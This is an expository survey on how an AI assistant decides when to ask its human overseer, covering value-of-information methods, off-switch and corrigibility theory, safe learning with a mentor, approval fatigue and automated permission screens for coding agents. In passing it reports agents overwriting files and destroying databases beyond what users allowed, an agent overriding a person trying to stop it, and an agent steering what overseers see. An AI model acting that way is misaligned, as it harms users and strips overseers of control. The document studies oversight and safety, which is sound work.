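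An answer about B doesn't change what the assistant does about A. Even if the overseer says that B is harmless, A is still harmful under two of the six remaining definitions. That is too risky, so the assistant refrains, as it would have without asking. The answer about B is still worth 1.43, and A is again the better question. This holds unless cases like B are more than twice as common as cases like A. If all six ambiguous combinations of features were equally common, an answer about A would be worth exactly twice as much as an answer about B.

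Disagreement is a better guide to whether a question is worth asking during training, when the answer will serve many later cases, than just before an action. To calculate directly how much an answer will help later, the assistant would need to predict which cases will come up. It may be able to do this reasonably well for a hospital ward, but probably not for the unfamiliar cases that make harm hard to define.

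### Letting a language model do the calculation

The care example comes with a list of definitions and their probabilities. An assistant that handles requests in ordinary language has to estimate these numbers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model do this in five steps:

1. Given a list of possibilities, such as the illnesses a patient might have, the model assigns each one a probability.
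2. It considers several closed questions, with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers.
3. For each question, it predicts how the user would reply if each possibility were true. Weighted by the probabilities from the first step, these predictions give the chance of each reply.
4. It adds each imagined reply to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.
5. It calculates how much better its best action would become on average and subtracts a fixed cost. It then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no net value is above zero.

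Dong and colleagues tested this on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, the model guessed which of 100 animals the user had in mind, and earned 1 point if it was right. In the second, it read part of a real conversation between a doctor and a patient and diagnosed one of 15 diseases, earning 10 points if it was right. In the third, it predicted which of three flights a user would prefer, given the user's last five choices. In the fourth, it bought a product online after the researchers had deleted details from the request, so that "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt".

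The researchers compared the value-of-information method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it was unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. In one diagnosis game, the threshold method stopped after nine questions, with 90% confidence in the wrong answer, irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information method kept asking and reached the right answer, constipation, after thirteen questions. In one animal game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions with a correct guess, though the model was only 55% confident, while the threshold method took seventeen questions to settle on the same animal. The threshold was 90% in both games, even though the diagnosis was worth ten times as much.

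The researchers report that the method matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned the baselines to each condition and the method needed no tuning. "Matched" seems to include some cases where the method scored slightly lower. For example, with GPT-4.1 and the lowest penalty per question, a baseline that always asked as many questions as allowed scored 14.40 in the two guessing games, while the method scored 14.14.

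The method clearly lost only at the two highest question costs, when Gemini played the guessing games. At the higher of these, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. This could not happen on average with accurate estimates, because the method would ask only when it expected a question to improve its score. Gemini must have overestimated the value of its questions. Its probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals, which is discouraging for use in a hospital assistant.

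Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a similar system, called REVOIR, and compared it with a version that maximizes information gain. On ambiguous factual questions, using a small Llama model, REVOIR reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The other version asked as many as nine and never reached 0.54, because it kept reducing its uncertainty after the answers had stopped improving. REVOIR also accounts for the possibility that a user will correct the assistant after it acts. It asked fewer questions when corrections were available, since acting and being corrected often provided the same information as asking. Relying on later correction is sensible for a factual question, but in case A the correction would come after the patient had missed her goodbye.

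Both studies used language models to play the users, and people don't answer in the same way. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 people play an operator who knows facts that an AI planner needs, such as a driver who has to be back early. When the planner proposed a plan that wouldn't work, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. Methods tested only on simulated users may look better than they are, because each reply tells the agent more than a person's would.

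Closed questions keep the calculation manageable because the model has to evaluate only a few possible replies, but they also limit what the assistant can learn. A person can't answer a yes-or-no question with "it depends on whether the damage is permanent." If the right definition of harm involves a feature that the assistant hasn't considered, an open reply is one of the few ways it could find out.

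Current models don't seem to do much of this reasoning unprompted. Tang and colleagues gave their planners 43 tasks and paired many of the hidden facts that change the best plan with similar facts that don't. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar facts that didn't. On most of the large tasks, they showed no preference for the facts that mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task there but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

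### The numbers come from the system in doubt

The assistant asks because its idea of harm may be wrong, yet it uses that same idea to decide whether asking is worthwhile. Suppose it puts the loss at 1 instead of 10. It then values an answer about A at 0.43 and an answer about B at 0.14. If asking counts as a loss of 0.5, the assistant asks about neither and goes ahead in both cases. An assistant that doesn't recognize a missed farewell as harm will probably also underestimate how bad it is.

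This is a serious objection, but the calculation tolerates some errors much better than others. With a penalty of 0.5 for asking, a question is worthwhile in both cases for any loss above 3.5, so an assistant that estimates the loss at 10 when it is 10,000 still asks. Overestimating the harm leads at worst to unnecessary questions, while underestimating it can lead to acts that nobody reviews. Developers should therefore lean towards high estimates, or have the overseers set the stakes for broad kinds of outcome in advance.

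The assistant can also treat the size of the loss as uncertain. If it thinks the loss is equally likely to be 1 or 100, the average is 50.5, which is high enough to make it stop and ask whichever value is correct. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives a principled reason for this uncertainty. It treats the rewards a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. In its example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and staying off the grass but never thinks about lava. Taken literally, these rewards send the robot straight through lava. But if the robot remembers that there was no lava in the situations it was designed for, it can infer that the rewards are not reliable evidence about lava, and either avoid it or ask for help. Similarly, a loss of 10 that developers chose with the labelled acts in mind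 is weak evidence of how bad a new kind of harm would be.

Another option is to avoid probabilities. Tang and colleagues score a hidden fact by the loss the safest plan could still incur if the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds. On the ward, the safest plan without an answer is to refrain, which at worst gives up a gain of 2. Asking is then worthwhile in every ambiguous case if the question itself causes a loss of less than 2, however few definitions classify the case as harmful. This method protects against bad probabilities, but it can't rank A against B, and it gives a far-fetched definition as much weight as a sensible one.

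None of these replies helps if the right definition is missing from the list. If all seven definitions wrongly classify an act as harmless, the calculated value of asking is zero. In the LessWrong discussion *Value of information four examples*, a graduate student in operations research pointed out that decision analysis tends to assume a "small world", in which the model is complete and unbiased, and that it is hard to predict what research will find before doing it.

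### Overconfidence

An assistant that is too sure of itself won't ask, even with the right definitions and the right stakes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), using a model with one robot and one human. The robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which lets the human switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes waiting as letting the human decide, so the model covers any query before an action.

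The robot's incentive to wait is the value of information. It is calculated as in cases A and B, by taking the smaller of the expected gain if the act is good and the expected loss if it is bad. If the human always chooses well, the incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the act is good or bad. It shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain.

If asking carried no penalty, even a tiny doubt would justify it, but any penalty means the doubt must reach some minimum. With the usual stakes and a penalty of 0.5 for asking, the assistant asks only if it puts the chance of harm between 5% and 75%. Suppose it has become overconfident and puts the chance at 1% in case B. It then values an answer at only 0.1, so it goes ahead without asking. If the real chance is one in seven, the answer would have been worth 1.43.

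Even an agent that asks may not correct its mistaken beliefs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines agents meant to learn a person's goals from their behaviour. If the agent starts with a wrong prior, or with a sign error in its model of what the person values, its beliefs may never converge on the truth, and it can have reason to override the person trying to stop it. The paper concludes that theorems about deference don't replace a working shutdown button.

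Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help a model decide whether to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models generally asked for less clarification when set to reason for longer. They suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer instead of considering whether to ask. In the planning tasks of Tang and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash asked 0.6 questions per task, and 98% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. It planned far better when it had all the facts from the start, so its main problem was not finding out what it needed to know. Asking so little may be a habit from training rather than a sign of real confidence, but the result for the user is the same.

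Developers can take the probabilities from a committee of definitions instead of from one model's stated confidence. They can also check those probabilities against cases that the overseer has already decided, although such cases are likely to be familiar. A cruder precaution is to assume a minimum chance of harm for any kind of act that the labels don't cover. If the minimum is 10%, and harm counts as a loss of 10 and a question as a loss of 0.5, the assistant would ask about such an act unless it already thought the act very likely to be harmful. For the most serious acts, a written rule that requires a question is safer than any calculation, and Pochampally's results suggest that at least some models follow such rules well.

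### Questions that only help together

The methods of Dong and colleagues and of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues value each question as if the agent had to act right after the answer, which can make useful questions look worthless. Suppose the assistant has to decide case A but can ask only about two other cases. In one, staff treat a fully informed patient against her will, and she ends up worse off. In the other, they switch a patient to an identical generic drug without telling or asking her, and her health is unaffected.

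Neither answer alone would change what the assistant does. After either answer about the first case, at least a third of the remaining definitions still make A harmful, so the assistant would refrain. The same is true of the second case. But if the overseer calls both cases harmful, only one definition remains, the one that requires only a lack of consent. The patient in case A did consent, so the assistant can go ahead and gain 2. This has a one in seven chance, so the pair of questions is worth 0.29. The assistant needs the second question only if the first answer is "harm", so it is worth starting if each question costs less than 0.2. An assistant that looks only one step ahead would value each question at zero and ask neither, even if they cost almost nothing.

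Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in a realistic task, scheduling shared rides. The planner's records left out a rule that no ride could last more than 25 minutes. When the planner had only the records, the rule made no difference to the best plan. When it also had the other hidden facts, missing the rule could lose it 14% of the best plan's value. For another hidden fact, the early return of vehicle 1, the loss could be 35% when the planner had only the records, but less than 1% when it had everything else.

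Looking further ahead would fix this, but the number of outcomes to consider grows quickly. With five candidate questions and two possible answers to each, there are 10 outcomes one step ahead and 1,000 three steps ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate doesn't look far ahead and leave better ones to future work. When every question seems worthless, an assistant could fall back on disagreement, which takes little computation because it doesn't depend on what the assistant would do next. The question about the patient treated against her will scores 0.99 bits on disagreement, so the assistant would ask it and could then see why the second question is useful.

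## How many questions are needed when mistakes cannot be undone

An assistant that works on a ward for years might make a million decisions. Suppose it gets 99.9% of them right, and each of its thousand mistakes has a 1% chance of doing irreversible harm. Its chance of never doing such harm is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

This assistant would still be a success by the standard of most guarantees in learning theory. They limit *regret*, the amount by which the learner's total reward falls short of a good reference policy's, so that it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. A learner that makes √T mistakes in T rounds meets this standard because its error rate falls towards zero, but it still makes 1,000 mistakes in the first million rounds and 10,000 in the first hundred million. The logarithmic label counts for well-chosen questions don't help either, since they don't limit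 the errors made along the way.

Learning by trial and error can be fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless its environment offers near-perfect rewards forever, the agent is eventually either destroyed or left unable to bring about its own destruction, and a capable agent that lost that ability would lose many others too. An agent caught in a trap still counts as acting optimally, because no policy can do better from there. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that traps make it impossible to guarantee low average regret without some further assumption.

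The agent could do nothing whenever it is unsure. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) analyses an agent that can either act, with a limited possible gain and an unlimited possible loss, or abstain for a guaranteed reward of zero. When it abstains, it does not learn what would have happened if it had acted. If every case is far from what the agent knows, it has no safe way to explore and can do no better than abstain forever. The paper's algorithm therefore acts only in a trusted region around familiar cases. The paper assumes that abstaining is always safe, which is false in case A.

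### A model in which the payoffs multiply

The remaining option is to ask. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out how many questions this takes. Their overseer, called a *mentor*, has a slightly different job. When the agent asks about a case, the mentor shows what they would do in it.

In each of T rounds the agent sees a case x_t and either takes an action y_t or asks. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. "Catastrophe" here means any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. If π is the mentor's policy, regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's:

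R_T = ∏_t μ_t(x_t, π(x_t)) − ∏_t μ_t(x_t, y_t)

If the mentor has a 99% chance of getting through all the rounds safely and the agent has a 95% chance, regret is 0.04. As the number of rounds, T, grows, the agent's total regret should fall towards zero, not just its average regret per round. This is possible because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful when it has more rounds to survive. The agent should also become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor falls towards zero.

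The agent never sees its payoffs. This is realistic, because people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. An assistant that gives a dangerous dose and gets away with it can't tell that the dose was dangerous. It can learn only from the mentor's answers, so each answer has to reveal something about other cases. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*:

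|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do in case x and copying what the mentor did in another case, x′. The right side is the distance between the two cases times a constant L. If L is 1 and the cases are 0.05 apart, copying the earlier answer adds at most five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

### Why occasional questions are not enough

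The first result is that, even with this assumption, worst-case regret tends to 1 if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls to zero. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

The proof represents each case as a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle and falling to zero at the borders. Because both actions are safe at the borders, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent therefore learns nothing about one section from an answer about another.

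Suppose L is 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten, because it never asks a question there. A wrong guess has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and on average half that. But the agent will guess wrong about 450,000 times, so it has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

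The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about each section. With a million sections, each wrong action would do so little harm that the chance of survival would still be at least 60% after a million wrong actions. The result holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of cases in advance.

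### Asking about unfamiliar cases

The mentor in this proof follows no pattern, because the safe action in each section is independent of the others. Real overseers are presumably more regular. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that isn't too complex.

One measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the class can classify in every possible way. The seven definitions of harm in the care example have a VC dimension of 2. They can classify two cases in all four ways: case A, and a case where a fully informed patient is treated against her will and ends up worse off. Definition w classifies both as harm, i only the first, c only the second, and the pair i and c neither. Three cases can be classified in eight ways, which would require eight definitions. The theorem requires a finite VC dimension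 and cases that don't cluster too tightly in any small region. It also covers cases in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, if the class meets a stricter condition called finite Littlestone dimension.

The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight. (If the class is infinite, it uses a finite set of policies that approximates it.) In each round it does the following:

1. With a fixed probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
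2. Otherwise, pick a policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and see what action it proposes.
3. Look for an earlier case within a set distance in which the agent asked and the mentor took that same action. If there is none, ask.
4. If there is one, take the proposed action.

The weighted vote limits how often the agent differs from the mentor. The check for similar cases limits the damage when they differ, because the agent acts alone only where the mentor did the same thing in a similar case. Neither would be enough by itself. *YRC-Bench* (2025) is a practical test of the same problem, in which a novice agent can hand control to an expert in environments that differ from its training. The methods it considers for deciding when to hand over control include random requests and novelty detection.

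The number of questions depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a case, and on a small number ε that the developers choose. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about εT mistakes, and each adds at most ε^(1/n) to the chance of catastrophe. Regret is therefore about T · ε^(1+1/n). Random questions dominate the total number, which is about √(T/ε). Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−2n/(2n+1)), which gives

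questions ≈ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))  and  regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1))

For a million rounds and one dimension, ε is 0.0001. The agent asks at random in a tenth of the rounds, or 100,000 times. It makes about 100 mistakes, each with at most a 0.0001 chance of catastrophe, so regret is about 0.01. The results get worse quickly as dimensions are added:

| Dimensions | Questions in a million rounds | Regret |
|---|---|---|
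| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 530,000 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 970,000 | 0.93 |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks in 72% of rounds, but the theorem guarantees only that its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 50 percentage points below the mentor's. A case now counts as familiar if it is within 0.27 of an earlier one, which is more than a quarter of a feature's range of 0 to 1. The expected number of mistakes is only about two, but each could be serious.

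These figures are upper limits that leave out constants, so they show a trend and don't predict how a particular assistant would perform. An agent that asked in every round would have no regret. But the trend is steep, since with ten dimensions the limit on regret falls to 0.01 only after 10^42 rounds.

### What this means for a concept with many features

Answers have to cover the whole space of cases. If an answer applies to cases within about 0.1 of the one asked about, a feature that runs from 0 to 1 takes about ten answers, and ten such features take about ten billion. Harm could easily depend on ten features that come in degrees, such as how severe the damage is, how long it lasts, how much the person understood and how freely they agreed. No hospital could answer 720,000 questions about them in a million decisions, let alone ten billion.

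In the earlier example, the assistant needed only ten questions to settle a definition built from ten yes-or-no features because it could invent the cases. On the ward, it has to take cases as they come. *Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, proposes a framework in which a learner may decline to predict but must never be wrong. The assistant could meet this standard by asking whenever any two remaining definitions disagree. If harm requires all ten features, and cases with few features come first, each answer eliminates just one definition, so the assistant asks 1,022 times instead of ten.

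Even so, 1,022 questions is far fewer than 720,000. Yes-or-no features help because the assistant never has to ask about the same combination twice, while a feature that comes in degrees always allows a new case. If developers can describe harm with a few discrete features without distorting it, they greatly reduce the number of questions. Asking about hypothetical cases before the assistant starts work reduces it too, but neither method helps if the list of features is wrong.

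### When an action changes what comes next

In the 2024 model, the regret formula compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of cases, so it doesn't penalise the agent for getting into situations that the mentor would have avoided. But on a ward, for example, holding back news today affects what a patient will agree to tomorrow. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which the agent and the mentor start from the same point and then act separately, so they can face different cases. There are no resets, and the agent may not be able to return to an earlier state. The agent now has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster.

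They prove that any algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much as the mentor in such an environment. The proof splits the agent's shortfall into two parts: the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches, and the loss from reaching worse states. To limit the second part, they treat a move away from the mentor's likely next states as a catastrophe. An agent that rarely makes such moves stays in states about as good as the mentor's, without having to know which states are good.

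Over T rounds with n dimensions, both the number of questions and the lost reward grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). In one dimension, the agent asks about 32,000 questions over a million rounds and loses about 3% of the total possible reward. In ten dimensions, it asks about 530,000 questions and loses 53%. For catastrophe alone, the newer analysis gives a regret of T^(−1/(2n+2)), with regret defined slightly differently. Over a million rounds in one dimension, this is 0.03, compared with 0.01 in the older analysis. The agent in the newer analysis asks a third as many questions but accepts more risk.

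Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are barely below T when there are many dimensions and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with a set of cases the mentor has already decided, so that its own questions don't have to cover the whole space. For the care assistant, these could be a hospital's past ethics consultations, although such records would probably cover the strangest cases least.

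### Mentors for Bayesian agents

An agent can do without a measure of similarity if it keeps probabilities over possible worlds. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that collects its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across those models. Such an agent avoids anything new, so it relies on a mentor for exploration. It is more likely to let the mentor decide the more it expects the mentor to outperform its own pessimistic plan, and it always lets the mentor decide when its plan's worst-case value is zero.

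A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if nobody has told it that such events are bad. The proof uses a second model of the world that is identical to the true one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two. If β, the agent's degree of pessimism, is high enough, the agent always takes the second model into account, so causing the event looks worthless to it.

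This approach is appealing because nobody has to define harm. But the guarantee covers only unprecedented events, so it also discourages harmless new acts and does nothing about harms that have already happened on the ward. It may also require extreme pessimism. Suppose the agent initially assigns 1% of its belief to the true model, and a thousandth of that to the model in which the event is fatal. For a 99% guarantee, β would have to be 99.99999%. If a harm is complicated to describe, the agent would probably assign even less belief to the model that includes it, and would need to be even more pessimistic. Watching the mentor make many decisions first would help, because the agent would then start with more belief in the true model.

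Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of handing a decision to the mentor goes to zero, but they give no limit on the number of questions. No one can compute their agent's beliefs in complex environments. The earlier *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* gives a limit on regret, but only for finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states. Its agent can also learn to do better than its mentor if the mentor acts safely and sometimes takes the best action.

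In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) apply a similar idea to predicting the mentor. Their agent keeps a set of plausible models of the mentor, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and asks with the remaining probability. If one model gives a 70% probability that the mentor would act and another gives 40%, the agent acts with a probability of 40%, refrains with a probability of 30% and asks the remaining 30% of the time. The more the models disagree, the more often the agent asks. It asks less often over time, and events that would be extremely unlikely with the mentor in charge remain unlikely, though the limit on their probability is much looser.

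In a toy test, the agent chose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the mentor. It asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in 20 runs. The theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, but if all the models start out equally likely, the limit for this test is about 10^50, which is far too loose to explain the good result.

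*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) recommends using this kind of cautious imitator to restrain agents that pursue rewards. It discourages an agent from anything the mentor *might* never do, whereas an ordinary imitator discourages only what the mentor is known never to do. The paper lists a continuing need for human oversight as a possible significant drawback.

### Whether harm fits the assumptions

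Local generalization fits some parts of harm much better than others. Uncertainty about the facts smooths many sharp differences between similar cases. Suppose the patient's father is dying, and she can say goodbye if staff withhold the news for six hours but not if they wait seven. A payoff is a chance of catastrophe, and nobody knows in advance when he will die, so each extra hour raises the risk slightly.

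A definition of harm can still have sharp boundaries. Whether a patient agreed to a delay could completely change the overseer's view of the case, even if nothing else about it changed. Plaut and colleagues answer a similar worry about X-rays by arguing that if the risk of cancer jumped when a spot grew from 3 mm to 3.1 mm, a good description of the cases would place those two spots far apart. The agent only needs a reliable way to tell when a case is unfamiliar, not the description itself.

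This is a reasonable answer for consent, which developers already know is important. It is weaker for a feature that nobody has thought of, because two cases that differ only in that feature look identical to the agent, and it treats one as a precedent for the other. Deciding which cases are similar in the ways that matter for harm is a large part of what the assistant was supposed to learn. The theorem also requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which the authors call a major open problem.

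Without the assumption, the problem is hopeless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell consider a mentor who takes an unusual action in only one hidden section of the range, when a mistake in any section is fatal. With 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, there is at least a 90% chance that the agent never asks about the hidden one. Over a million rounds, about 100 cases will fall in it. If the agent never tries the unusual action, the first of those cases is fatal, but trying it in the wrong section is fatal too. All this holds even though the mentor's policy is very simple.

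The mentor also has to be nearly perfect for low regret to mean much. If the mentor had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each decision, they would get through a million decisions safely only 37% of the time. For a 99% chance of getting through them safely, the risk per decision could be no more than about one in 100 million. It seems unlikely that any nurse or panel is this reliable. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe. Low regret also means that the assistant copies the mentor's faults. If staff routinely mislead patients, the assistant can do the same with zero regret.

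The algorithm also treats the mentor's policy as fixed. If an overseer calls the same case harmless on Monday and harmful on Tuesday, no policy in the class fits both answers, and a stored answer may be unreliable even for an identical case. Cohen and colleagues allow a mentor whose choices are partly random, but one of the agent's models must describe that randomness correctly. Neither guarantee holds if the mentor changes their mind in ways that no model describes.

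Familiar cases can also be dangerous. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 runs by AI agents. Of the unsafe actions it found, 75% were irreversible, and the agents took 97% without acknowledging any risk. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. Agents routinely overwrite files, so a check for unfamiliar cases might well have missed many of these actions. A rule requiring agents to ask a human before any irreversible action would be more likely to catch them, as long as the agent or a separate check can recognise which actions are irreversible.

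## Asking without exhausting the people who answer

A rule that sends every irreversible action to a human works only if the human reads the requests. A nurse who has answered two hundred questions since the start of a shift is probably no longer thinking about each one, but the theoretical query counts are based on the assumption that an overseer's last answer is as good as the first. After enough requests, the overseer approves them without really looking, which people who build AI agents call *approval fatigue*. Both Anthropic and the search company Perplexity name it as a core weakness of step-by-step approval, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

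The query budget limits how much of the overseer's attention the assistant uses, and each question can lower the quality of later answers. Suppose an overseer who gets n questions in a shift answers a fraction 1 − n/100 of them carefully. The overseer then gives 9 careful answers to 10 questions, 25 to 50, and only 16 to 80. If the assistant asks its most valuable questions first, it should stop well before 50, because the last few add little and make the overseer less careful about the important ones.

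### What happens when an agent asks about everything

The best data come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts with an automated check for most subscribers. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence behind the change.

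The main experiment used 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

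Fatigue could explain why detection fell from 17% to 5%, but not why roughly five in six testers approved a dangerous command while they were still fresh. That may be partly because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also added little as a second line of defence, stopping six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed.

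Anthropic was assessing its own product in an announcement that recommends it. Dangerous commands also differ from contested moral cases in having a right answer. Others can see that an overseer who approves deleting a live database has made a mistake, but an overseer who calls case A harmless may believe it, so nobody can tell from the answer whether they were paying attention. A careless answer can still do lasting damage. If the overseer would call case A harm on reflection but clicks "no harm" out of habit, the care assistant discards every definition that doesn't require a lack of consent and then has no reason to ask about consent again.

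In normal use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts about single actions. Most commands are routine, so this doesn't prove that people were careless. The number of people who avoid the prompts altogether is more worrying. Among users, 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

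The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents it covers. In 80 reports users had let all actions through, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little to judge by. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks the same whatever the script contains.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated how the number of requests affects safety, using 125 possible actions by a coding agent, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model scored each action for risk, and a simulated reviewer looked at those above a threshold. The reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through,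 compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. A reviewer who stayed reliable for 50 reviews did best when seeing 72% of the actions.

Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the assumption leads almost directly to some such optimum. Anthropic's testers also started far below perfect reliability. The simulation is a good reason to look for a best rate of asking below 100%, but a hospital can't use it to determine that rate.

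### Screening out routine cases

An assistant can save people the most attention by never asking about routine cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and undo. Everything else goes to a language model that sees the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve. This model first makes a quick judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

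In Anthropic's tests, the screen wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the model treated this as permission to overwrite the recorded history. The extent of consent is also uncertain in Case A, where the patient agreed that staff could hold back bad news, but it isn't clear that she agreed to miss a last goodbye.

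Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that the automated checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits. Stronger models didn't reliably do better. Of these 143 actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own.

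The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the screens also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The samples were small, with only 24 forbidden actions for Claude Code, and the added rules were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key. Still, this suggests that screens fail most often on ambiguous cases, and that a more capable screen can't make up for missing answers from people.

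Screens also miss harm when they lack information about what an action will do, and supplying that information helps. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a screen that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and then judges the effects. On tasks where a harmless-looking tool secretly destroyed files, 7.8% ended in harm with this screen, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. A hospital's screen could similarly look up what a treatment will do to a patient, but it would still have no information on whether the overseer counts the result as harm.

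An automated screen saves attention, but it now decides which cases a human sees. If the care assistant's screen used only the narrowest definition of harm, which requires all three features, it would pass cases A and B as routine and nobody would hear about them. It should pass a case only if all the surviving definitions agree that the act is harmless, and overseers still need to check a random sample of what it passes. If one passed case in 200 should have gone to a human, a sample of 200 will miss every such case 37% of the time. A sample of about 600 will include at least one 95% of the time. (An agent that deliberately controls what overseers see is a further problem, which random sampling alone may not solve.)

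Blocking an action can also keep a case from reaching a person. When Claude Code's screen blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user, and the product returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Leaving the block with the agent is sensible when another route exists. But in case A neither option is clearly safe, so the screen should send the case to a person rather than back to the assistant.

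### Asking about plans, rules and groups of cases

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of these rejections must have been about design rather than safety, but people were at least reading the plans. This fits Anthropic's estimate that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions and only 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a feature that lets users edit and approve a whole plan before the agent starts, although they can still step in later.

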